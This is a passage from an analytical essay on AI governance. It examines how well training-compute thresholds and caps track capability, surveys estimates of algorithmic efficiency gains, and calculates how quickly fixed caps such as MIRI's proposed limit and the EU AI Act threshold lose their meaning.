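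Before post-training, a model with more compute often scores below one with less, but the best scores after post-training rise steadily with compute. Zhang and colleagues also checked whether a line fitted to these best scores in one period held in the next. It held on four of six benchmarks, where the share of new models below the line stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, the line kept rising over time.

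Two points is a wide margin for a cap, however, because if 96% of new models fall below the line instead of 98%, twice as many as expected are above it. The periods in that check were also short, and those after the first covered less than a year in total. And the method sets aside the top 2% of models to keep odd results from distorting the curve, but those are the models a cap would most need to anticipate.

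### Models that break the ranking

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 in the same year. GPT-5 is clearly more capable, though Epoch AI judges that it took less training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale, which is the basis of Epoch's Capabilities Index. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty from these scores, without using any information about compute. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 on this scale, and GPT-5 scores 2.65 in its "high" setting. The leading models gained about 0.55 a year, so the gap between the two is about a year of progress.

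The same work shows how much compute such a gap would normally require. Within three generations of Meta's Llama models, each trained by a single recipe in several sizes, ability rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. At the average slope, going from 2.09 to 2.65 takes about 28 times the compute, though the slopes of the individual generations give estimates from 16 to more than 100 times. OpenAI made this gain with less training compute than before, so ranking the two models by training compute would have put them in the wrong order. The gain seems to have come mostly from reasoning training and from letting the model think longer before it answers.

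The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP similarly places GPT-4 above the line and two almost certainly stronger models below it. GPT-4 was trained with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 × 10^24, and gpt-oss-120B with about 5 × 10^24. The latter two were near the frontier in 2025, and MIRI used them as reference points for its cap. GPT-4 scores only 1.60 on Ho and colleagues' scale, on which the leading models of 2025 reached 2.5.

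Mathematics scores support the same conclusion. GPT-4o, a successor that Ho and colleagues rate somewhat above GPT-4, got 50% on the hardest MATH problems, according to Epoch AI. Zhang and colleagues put the upper boundary of scores for models trained with 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of GPT-4's compute, at 54%. The test conditions were not identical, so the four-point difference means little, but a twentyfold difference in compute should have produced a clear gap if compute alone determined scores.

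GPT-4 dates from early 2023 and the two models trained with less compute date from 2025, so better methods explain much of this reversal. But a fixed threshold doesn't adjust for better methods, so the older, weaker model is presumed to pose systemic risk while the newer ones are not.

Outsiders can no longer check whether such reversals are common among frontier models. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues wrote that the training compute of most frontier models was no longer public, and they based their forecasts on release dates instead. There seem to be no public estimates of training compute for the leading closed models of 2026. The large studies also have gaps at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models, and the models that Zhang and colleagues added for the period up to March 2026 all have open weights. The relation between compute and ability is therefore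 best documented for models some way behind the frontier, while a threshold or cap mainly concerns models at the frontier.

### From test scores to real abilities

Benchmarks are proxies for the abilities that worry regulators, such as helping to build a weapon or doing AI research without supervision. There is no agreed way to score those abilities themselves, so it is hard to measure how well benchmarks reflect them.

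METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long tasks can get before models start to fail at them, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. Ho and colleagues found that the combined ability score explained 85% of the variation in this length on a logarithmic scale. The median single benchmark explained 62%, and a few gave worse predictions than using no benchmark at all. A broad average of tests therefore does track something beyond the tests themselves. However, METR's tasks are also a kind of benchmark, and Ho and colleagues point out that benchmarks generally lack realism and cover only a small part of the work that people are paid for.

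A model's score also depends on the tools and software used with it. Pimpale and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple set of tools and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that involves repairing faults in real software. It solved about 33% of the problems. With the best publicly known set-up, the same model solved 62%. Its training compute was the same in both cases, so a formula based on training compute alone would predict the same score for both.

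Researchers have measured the error in predicting loss from compute and scores from loss, but nobody seems to have measured the error in predicting a model's ability to cause harm from its scores.

### What number would "human level" be?

A cap meant to hold AI at roughly human level requires an estimate of the training compute, in FLOP, at which AI reaches that level. The best-known method for deriving one is the Direct Approach, which Barnett and Besiroglu published in 2023 and Epoch AI built into a forecasting model. It estimates how much training compute a model would need for its work to be indistinguishable from a human expert's.

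Suppose a judge reads a scientific paper to decide whether an expert or a model wrote it. For an ideal judge, the average evidence per token in a text by a human equals the model's excess loss, the part of the loss above the floor, because the excess measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. As the model improves, each token provides less evidence, so the judge has to read more. Once the judge would need more text than a whole paper contains, the model can write papers that pass as an expert's. The scaling law then gives the amount of compute needed to reduce the excess loss to that level.

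The method requires two further numbers, and Epoch AI relied on a poll of its own staff for both. The first is how much text the model must be able to produce before a judge can tell it from a human's work. The range is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, and a typical scientific paper has about 5,600. The second is how much more text a human judge needs than an ideal judge to tell the difference, for which the median guess was 53 times as much. Epoch AI calls its inputs "highly speculative".

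A worked example shows how much the estimate depends on them. Suppose the judge wants odds of 100 to 1, which takes 4.6 units of evidence (the natural logarithm of 100). For a paper of 5,600 tokens to pass, the model's excess loss must fall to 4.6 × 53 / 5,600, or about 0.044. By the Hoffmann law, again with 20 tokens per parameter, that takes roughly 3 × 10^28 FLOP. A text that only has to pass for 2,000 tokens takes about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, while one of 222,000 tokens takes about 10^39, far more than anyone could ever use. These figures all assume the methods of the early 2020s and extend the scaling law well beyond the training runs it was based on.

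Barnett and Besiroglu's approach gives a soft upper bound on the training compute needed. A model that can imitate expert work perfectly can do the work, but perfect imitation may not be necessary. Somebody could find a way to produce good reasoning that takes less compute than copying human text token by token. Epoch AI therefore shifts the whole distribution towards 10^25 by an amount that is also a judgement, two sevenths of the distance on a logarithmic scale, so that an estimate of 10^32 becomes 10^30.

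An upper bound is unsuitable for setting a cap because it only indicates how much compute would probably be enough for human-level work. Setting a cap requires knowing how much would certainly be too little, which the method doesn't estimate.

Even with better data, it would be hard to predict from compute when a model will reach "human level", because the term treats ability as one quantity and models are better at some tasks than others. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall score predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on a benchmark of geography from images, where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. Mertens and colleagues measured a 41-fold spread in efficiency on the general exam and a 186-fold spread in mathematics, which suggests that some developers had trained for mathematics in particular. A model trained with a given amount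 of compute can therefore surpass human experts in one field and still be mediocre in another.

Training compute predicts capability least well for narrow systems. Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, and the early ones involved almost no training in the modern sense. Any limit that allows a useful language model also allows a superhuman chess program, which is harmless. It also allows specialised biological models, unless they have a lower limit of their own, as they did in the revoked US order.

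## How fast does the compute needed for a given ability fall?

Better methods and data cut the training compute needed for a given ability several-fold every year. Most central estimates range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, each with large uncertainty. The low estimates cover pre-training up to 2023, while the high ones are based on how little compute developers have needed to match recent models and include some of the gains from post-training.

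### Efficiency gains and effective compute

The compute efficiency gain of a new method or dataset is the factor by which it reduces the training compute needed for a given ability. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since some reference date. Suppose a model needs 10^24 FLOP to score 50% on a test in 2024, and a year later a better method gets the same score with 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The efficiency gain is four, so a developer who uses 10^24 FLOP with the better method in 2025 has 4 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute relative to 2024.

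Some authors use "effective compute" more broadly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies a threefold yearly gain from better methods by 1.5 for cheaper chips and 2.5 for larger budgets to estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Cheaper chips and larger budgets don't change what a given number of operations can do, so only the gain from methods and data matters for a limit set in FLOP.

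Researchers distinguish two kinds of progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to match an ability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the rise in the best models' ability that comes from better methods rather than more compute. Catch-up progress is fairly easy to observe from release dates, test scores and compute estimates. To measure frontier progress, researchers have to infer from scaling laws how good a model would have been if it had been trained with today's compute but older methods.

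Catch-up can be faster because later developers know that the ability is within reach, may have read how the first developer achieved it, and can train on the first model's outputs. Training on outputs, known as distillation, doesn't help the leading developer advance. Epoch AI points out that a developer whose largest run took 10^25 FLOP can use distillation to copy its best model with less compute, but not to make a better one.

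A cap is vulnerable mainly to catch-up progress. *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that a cap has to come down once somebody can train a dangerous model with less compute than the cap allows. Catch-up rates apply directly when a model with the ability already exists, as with the models above 10^24 FLOP that MIRI's draft agreement would leave in use. If no model has the ability yet, developers have nothing to imitate, so frontier progress is the better guide until one does.

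### The main estimates

The most widely quoted figure, a fall of about threefold a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, who used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of two to six a year. Epoch AI has since used updated data to publish a much wider interval for the 2024 paper, a factor of 1.5 to 64 a year. The paper covers only pre-training and its data end before reasoning models appeared, so it is now mostly of historical interest.

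Ho's next estimate uses the scale on which Ho and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks. They assume that

C = k × ln F + b

where C is a model's ability on that scale, F its training compute, k the ability gained from extra compute, and b the quality of the methods and data. For k they used the average slope of the three Llama generations, 0.168. With k fixed, they could work out b for every other model, and among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly efficiency gain is then e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about six.

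The interval around the sixfold yearly gain runs from one, meaning no progress, to fifty. Most of the uncertainty comes from k. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a fourfold gain per year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and a twentyfold gain. A lower k means that extra compute adds less ability, so more of the improvement must come from better methods. The data include only four models from each generation, and Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 is so different.

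Their central figures also imply that better methods and data produced a little over half of the frontier's rise of 0.55 points a year. Mertens and colleagues attributed more of the frontier's progress to compute, probably in part because they left out reasoning models. Every model that advanced the frontier on Ho and colleagues' scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025), Aaron Scher, the first author of MIRI's draft agreement, measured catch-up directly. He took test scores from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and compute figures from Epoch AI's database. For each of a dozen score thresholds, he selected the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute against their release dates.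 The median slope was a sixteenfold fall per year. The mean, weighted by his confidence in each line, was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. At those rates, the compute needed for a given score halves every two to three months. He forecast a twentyfold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

In 2026 Ho reviewed these estimates for Epoch AI. His best guess is that the training compute needed for a given ability, including post-training, falls by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He warns that his guess might be different on another day. He cites OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on the MMLU exam. From that difference he calculates that training efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year.

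| Estimate | Evidence | What it measures | Fall per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | Pre-training compute for a fixed performance | about 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%, updated data) |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmark scale; k from 12 Llama models | Frontier progress, mostly pre-training | about 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI (Scher) | Record-setting models, 2023–2025 | Catch-up, with some post-training gains | 16-fold (median), 57-fold (weighted mean) | 2 to 200 (80%, around a forecast of 20) |
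| Epoch AI | Review of the literature | All training, including post-training | about 10-fold (best guess) | 2 to 50 (80%) |

Prices offer a rough check on these estimates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running a model at a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. Counting only open models, to remove the effect of competition, and adjusting for falling hardware prices reduces this to about threefold. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed "maybe ~4x/year" in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The costs of running and training a model may fall at different speeds, though. Scher took the price data as a small reason to lower his estimate.

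### How a few models produce such different rates

Scher's lowest threshold had 80 models above it, but each trend line uses only the two to eight models that set records. On these lines, the compute needed falls 8.6-fold a year at the 20-point threshold (eight models), 210-fold a year at 25 points (seven models), and nearly 30,000-fold a year at 45 points (six models, released between February and September 2025).

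The 45-point line begins with Grok 3, which xAI trained with a very large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the same threshold with roughly a tenth as much. This gap reflects a difference in efficiency between the two companies, but it looks like rapid progress on a line fitted to release dates. Without the 45-point line, Scher's weighted mean would drop from 57-fold to about 25-fold.

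Ho's more extreme example is GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the compute. If the compute needed fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or roughly 240 million, in a year.

Errors in the compute figures matter most among record-setting models, because a model whose compute is badly underestimated will appear to set a record. In an early version of his analysis, Scher estimated that the compute needed fell about 200-fold a year, a result he traced to wrong entries for a couple of models. Ho and colleagues had tried the same approach on their own scale and got estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. They considered the result unreliable and put it in an appendix. Scher objects that their preferred method, which uses 12 Llama models, relies on even less data.

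The choice of models matters just as much in larger datasets. In the 809-model dataset used by Mertens and colleagues, progress shared by the whole field cut the compute needed for a given MMLU-Pro score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last of three periods, or about 3.5-fold a year. By the end of the data, the smallest model from a major developer to score 15%, after a correction for guessing, needed 50 times less compute than the first such model in January 2023, a reduction of at least sixfold a year. With small developers included, the reduction was nearly 8,000-fold, or about sixtyfold a year.

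For a cap, the fall in the minimum compute needed for a given ability matters more than the fall in the average, but it is harder to measure because a single outlier model or bad compute estimate can determine it.

Comparing two models from the same company avoids some of these problems. Scher estimates that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, the company's Qwen3-30B-A3B did better with 7.8 × 10^23, about one-eleventh as much. At that rate, the compute needed would fall more than fortyfold in a year. But the newer model generates lengthy reasoning before it answers, and it used about seven times as many tokens to complete the index's tests.

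### Objections to the estimates

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the combined benchmark scale, thinks Scher's figure is too high. He first argued that it was high mainly because of two models that used compute inefficiently, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted mean fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah withdrew the claim, though he still thought the drop in the mean was large for so few models.

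His other objections are harder to test. Developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time, so newer models may score higher than their real ability warrants. Scher accepts both as important limitations. This is a serious weakness for a cap, because a model that has only learned to pass the tests is not evidence that a smaller training run can produce a dangerous ability.

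Shah also objects to counting reasoning models, since they need less training compute but use more on each answer. Scher replies that learning to reason is progress in methods, like earlier changes in model design, and that the cost of an answer is usually trivial next to the harm at stake. He cites a paper in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Shah answers that for tasks at the edge of what models can do, running costs are high enough to matter. Scher's view suits the question of a cap better, because a developer can stay under a limit on training compute and still gain abilities by running a small model for longer on each answer.

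Scher and Shah ended up with fairly similar forecasts of the compute needed to roughly match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scored 65.9 on the index. Scher predicted that by late September 2026 somebody would reach 65 points with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentyfold reduction. Shah predicted about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a nearly thirteenfold reduction. Shah added that this measure would overstate true catch-up progress, but he agreed that threefold was too low.

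A different objection applies to the threefold figure itself. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the 2024 paper treats all laboratories as having equally good methods at any given date. In simplified form, the paper's model is

L = B / (D^β × e^(g × t))

where L is the loss, B a constant, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years. β describes how much more data lowers the loss, and g how much the passage of a year lowers it. The yearly rate of progress is g / β. Now suppose that laboratories with good methods can lead the field with modest datasets, while weaker ones make up for poor methods with more data. Large datasets will then go together with poor methods, data will look less useful than it is, and the estimate of β will be too low. That makes the rate of progress too high. If the best laboratories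 also have the largest datasets, the error runs in the opposite direction.

The bias could be large. β is near 0.37 in controlled experiments, including the refit in *Chinchilla Scaling*, but about 0.04 in the 2024 paper's fit. Taken at face value, the difference means the paper overstates the growth rate by a factor of nine. Dividing the exponent by nine turns a threefold gain a year (e^1.1) into a gain of about 1.13-fold. Whitfill calls this a first pass and says the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 paper attributes the gap to the size of the models in its dataset.

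Ho concedes that this is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". His later method avoids part of the problem by measuring how much compute helps among models that share a recipe, but it relies on very few such models. Scher's lines don't use β, although differences between laboratories affect them in another way, as Grok 3 showed. A gain of 1.13-fold a year would also be hard to reconcile with the two Qwen models or with gpt-oss-20b. But those comparisons include post-training, which the 2024 paper left out, so they don't settle how fast pre-training improved before 2023.

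### What drives the fall

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 were released nearly six years apart. If methods and data became ten times more efficient each year, they would have become about a million times more efficient over that period, yet the two models are built in broadly similar ways. Researchers have offered two explanations for gains of that size.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that a few inventions save more compute the larger the training run is. They tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that the 2024 paper implies for 2012 to 2023. To do this, they took a small transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and replaced its modern parts with older ones. Moving a normalisation step had cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.87, a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44, and a newer activation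 function by 1.17. If such savings multiplied, the modern version should have been 3.4 times as efficient as a 2017-style one. The measured gain was 1.33, or 2.7 by another way of comparing the runs, so improvements of this kind are far too small to explain the 22,000-fold gain.

They then compared transformers of several sizes with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older design that reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. At about 10^15 FLOP, an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as a transformer to reach the same loss. At 3 × 10^16 FLOP, it needed 26 times as much. This ratio grew by a factor of about 2.6 for every tenfold increase in compute. If that trend continued to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which the paper takes as the frontier in 2025, an LSTM would need nearly 20,000 times as much compute as a transformer.

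In the paper's full accounting, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers contributes a factor of 846 at that scale. Balancing model size and data better, as Chinchilla showed how to do, contributes a factor of nearly 10. Together these two changes make up 91% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, and all other improvements together contribute a factor of about 2.5. For 2012 to 2023, the method gives a total gain of 6,930-fold, or 2.23-fold a year.

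The LSTM runs all used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate extrapolates their trend across more than six orders of magnitude. Few people have tried to scale LSTMs well, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or change its slope.

If they are right, the usual definition of effective compute is misleading, because the efficiency gain depends on the size of the run and on the method used for comparison. As a mixture-of-experts transformer grows with the frontier, its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but it always needs half the compute of an ordinary transformer, so the yearly progress by that comparison is zero. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that observers can mistake the growing benefit of one old invention for a steady stream of new ones.

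If efficiency gains depend on training runs getting larger, they should stop when runs stop growing, which would help a cap work. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers found methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. Under a lasting limit, they might look for methods that get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

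The transformer also dates from 2017, and nearly every model in Scher's data already used it. So the switch to transformers can't explain why the compute needed for a given score fell so fast after 2023.

The second explanation is better data. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, observes that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design and training set-up as Llama 2 but is vastly more capable. Llama 2's training data was mostly random web pages, while Qwen3's included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions close to what benchmarks test. AI companies also pay experts to write questions and worked answers, and two suppliers of such data, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion. Millidge admits that he is arguing from experience, and proposes training old and new model designs on both old and new data to see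 which change helps more.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, reports an experiment of this kind. It crossed seven published model recipes with seven public datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. In runs of 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and six years of better model recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The measured joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, compared with the 44-fold gain that would result if the two savings multiplied.

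That is about half the yearly factor usually quoted for pre-training, and the runs were tiny. Clean data probably matters more to small models, which have little capacity to waste, and many newer designs help mainly by making very large runs possible. On the other hand, the datasets were mostly different selections of the same public web pages. The experiment left out synthetic data and expert-written material, which Millidge thinks have helped the most.

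The LSTM experiments couldn't have detected much of this. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on ordinary text and didn't vary the data, so training material chosen to resemble exam questions wouldn't have affected their results. They cite a large comparison of datasets whose makers claimed a tenfold saving in compute for the best one, though most common web datasets were within a factor of three of each other. In a later post, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates progress at fixed data and model size at around 1.6-fold a year.

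The data explanation fits recent years better. Ho notes that models improved considerably over the year before his review without much growth in training compute, which is difficult to explain by methods that help only at larger scale. He isn't convinced that data explains all the progress, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

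### Post-training

Much of the recent improvement in AI has come from reinforcement learning, which the estimates capture badly. The 2024 paper excluded post-training. Later estimates include some of its benefits because they use the scores of finished models, but there is little data on how much compute post-training used, since few developers publish it.

The available estimates are rough. The table in Epoch AI's review lists a finding that individual post-training techniques usually improved performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would, and an estimate that the first reasoning models' gains on science and mathematics tests were equivalent to about a tenfold increase. These are one-time gains, not yearly rates. Anthropic once gave a yearly rate of threefold for post-training, but called it informal and offered no reasoning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the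 inference cost burden* says that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, but that it has probably become substantially more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3.

The missing figures can also make progress look faster than it was. Scher's compute numbers generally cover pre-training alone. He believes post-training added less than 10% for the vast majority of models in his dataset, but names Grok 4 as one that used a lot of post-training compute. When a developer moves compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, such a dataset lists fewer operations for a better model, even if the total hasn't fallen.

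## How long can a fixed limit keep its meaning?

If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling at the rates researchers have estimated, an ability that now takes a hundred times more compute than a cap allows will fit under the cap in one to four years. A cap can therefore hold AI below a given level of ability only if governments lower it over time or stop methods from improving. The EU, however, is under pressure to raise its threshold, because the number lawmakers chose in 2023 to pick out the most advanced models now covers many ordinary ones.

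### How fast a cap loosens

Let A be the compute that an ability takes to train today, L the cap, and r the factor by which the compute needed falls each year. The ability fits under the cap after

t = log(A / L) / log(r)

years. With A at 10^26 FLOP and L at MIRI's 10^24, A / L is 100. The table gives the result for three rates from the low, middle and high end of the main estimates. It also shows how much compute a developer would need with today's methods to match a 10^24 run carried out one or two years from now.

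| Fall per year (r) | Years until a 10^26 ability fits under 10^24 | Today's equivalent of a 10^24 run in one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^27 |

Epoch AI's 80% interval for r, from 2 to 50, gives anything from 6.6 years down to 14 months.

A wider margin between the cap and the training compute an ability requires adds little time. Each further factor of ten adds 2.1 years if that compute falls threefold a year, one year if it falls tenfold and about seven months if it falls sixtyfold. Aguirre's cap of 10^27 is a thousand times MIRI's, so at those rates an ability that starts out above both caps would fall below his 6.3 years, three years or 1.7 years sooner than it would fall below MIRI's.

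A pause like the one in *AI 2040* would have to last at least a decade. If the training compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, it falls by a factor of 59,000 over ten years. A cap of 10^24 operations would then have to drop to 1.7 × 10^19 to still exclude the same abilities. A single H100 running at half its peak 16-bit speed could perform that many operations in under ten hours. MIRI chose to start even monitoring only at 10^22, partly so that hobbyists wouldn't break the rules by accident.

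MIRI's limit would lose some of its meaning before it took effect. MIRI expects that to take one to two years, during which nothing would restrict research, and it left a margin based on a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. If the fall were sixtyfold a year, a training run at the cap after two years would match a run of 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP using the methods of late 2025. That is nearly eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3, the largest run on its list of models above 10^25 FLOP.

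Negotiators could correct for the delay by writing a lower number into the final text. After two years, the equivalent of the original 10^24 limit would be about 10^23 at a rate of threefold a year, 10^22 at tenfold and 3 × 10^20 at sixtyfold. At tenfold, the cap would equal the threshold where MIRI's proposed monitoring starts, so there would no longer be a band of runs that need approval.

All these figures assume that r stays constant, which is doubtful under a cap. Researchers estimated the rates from years in which the largest training runs kept growing and companies were free to try any method. A cap would end that growth, and some proposals would also end that freedom. The formula also assumes that methods improve as fast for runs below the cap as they have for the field as a whole, but some of the largest known gains were greater in larger runs.

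The highest rates also describe catch-up, so they may be too high for an ability that no model has yet. Nobody knows A for the abilities that most worry advocates of a cap, so the formula can show how quickly a margin shrinks but not whether the margin was large enough to begin with.

### Why triggers go up and caps come down

Two effects of falling training costs explain why the two kinds of limit need opposite revisions. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call them the access effect and the performance effect. Under the access effect, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys better performance each year, so the biggest spenders reach abilities that nobody had before. In their illustration, a large company gains a new ability first, a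 mid-sized firm gains it later, and by the time an individual can afford it, the large company has moved well beyond it.

Pilz and colleagues measure cost in money, so the effects they describe include cheaper chips as well as better methods. For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Cheaper chips let more people afford 10^24 FLOP, though they don't change what that much compute can do. At the price Heim and Koessler gave for 2024, a 10^26 FLOP run cost about $70 million. If better methods cut the compute needed for the same ability to 10^24 FLOP over 4.2 years, the cost would fall to $700,000. If chips also kept doubling in performance per dollar every two years, it would be closer to $160,000.

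A trigger aimed at the most advanced models has to rise with the performance effect, because unfamiliar dangers will probably appear first in the models of the biggest spenders. A cap is meant to keep certain abilities out of everyone's reach, so it has to fall as the access effect makes those abilities cheaper to develop.

The EU has faced pressure to raise its compute threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher number to reduce the burden on their own firms, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* for MLex, a regulatory news service. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, also supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to one, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory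 threshold a looming test*. The EU amended the AI Act that July, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the changes did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models.

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models, including one from the oil company Aramco, that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It lists another 22 that it can't confidently place below that amount. The newest models on the list date from about mid-2025, so the true number is almost certainly higher now. The count is also rather uncertain, because Epoch AI rates only nine of the estimates as high-precision. For many of the others, it inferred compute from benchmark scores. When it tried that method on models whose compute it knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

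Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how the number of frontier AI models will grow in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They expected the world's total AI compute to grow about 4.1-fold a year and assigned 30–40% of it to training models for release. They then divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023.

| Models released by the end of the year | 2026 (median) | 2028 (median) | 2028 (90% interval) |
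|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 77 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 24 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 2 | 27 | 9–56 |

Kumar and Manning checked their method against the real counts for 2020 to 2023, and all of them fell inside its 90% intervals. This is weak evidence, since they also fitted the method to those years. They think their medians are more likely too low than too high, because the database they used leaves out less notable models. But the figures also include models that the Act doesn't regulate, such as those offered only in China.

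Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) separately forecasts about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Its low and high scenarios for 2027 give about 10 and 80. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds.

Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold tied to the largest training run so far. If the threshold covers every new model within a factor of ten of that run, the median forecast stays at 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with 90% intervals ranging from 6 to 35 across those years. That is close to the 10 to 20 models that Erben, Negele and colleagues recommended for the EU.

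However, a higher threshold would miss more models like DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which were near the frontier at release but already fell below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission would have to notice these models and designate them one by one.

Heim and Koessler describe a regulatory dilemma. Better methods let developers reach worrying abilities with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But a lower threshold would cover start-ups and universities that can't easily carry the burden, and would give the regulator more work. They add that a regulator may learn that certain models are harmless, and that society may get better at defending itself. They therefore see progress in methods as setting the fastest rate at which the threshold might have to fall. It could be right to lower it more slowly, or even to raise it.

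Most of these considerations matter less for a cap. The cost of compliance is no reason to let AI become more capable than people can safely handle. Better defences could justify a higher cap for misuse dangers such as cyberattacks, but they would help much less against a superintelligence that nobody could contain.

The gap between the two kinds of limit would widen quickly. Epoch AI's median forecast is that the largest training run will grow 4.6-fold a year. If a trigger rises at that rate and a cap starts at the same number but falls threefold a year, they will be about 190-fold apart after two years. If the cap has to fall tenfold a year, they will be over 2,000-fold apart in the same time.

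### Ways of changing the number

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the EU's threshold when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art". The Commission does this by delegated act, which does not require new primary legislation. Heim and Koessler read the Act as referring to the most advanced models at the time, so the threshold should change as the frontier advances. The Act also lists hardware efficiency as a reason for amendments. Heim and Koessler suspect that this reflects a misunderstanding, since more efficient hardware makes operations cheaper but not more powerful.

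Delegated acts have so far been slow. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans in September, but more than eight months later it had committed to nothing. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it would have halved in that time. If it falls tenfold a year, it would have dropped to a fifth. For the EU, the delay mostly means that some developers do avoidable paperwork.

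With a cap, the same delay could do lasting damage. Peter Barnett of MIRI (not the Barnett who co-wrote the Direct Approach) explains in *The Closing Window* that nobody can verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. Ordinary training spreads copies over many chips and saves many checkpoints. Lowering the cap later would restrict new runs but could not reliably remove a dangerous model trained while the cap was too high.

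The emergency power in MIRI's draft is faster, but either the United States or China could veto a lower cap and let it lapse after 30 days. The old cap would then return and allow more capable AI every month. It would be safer for the cap to fall on a fixed schedule unless both countries agreed to hold it.

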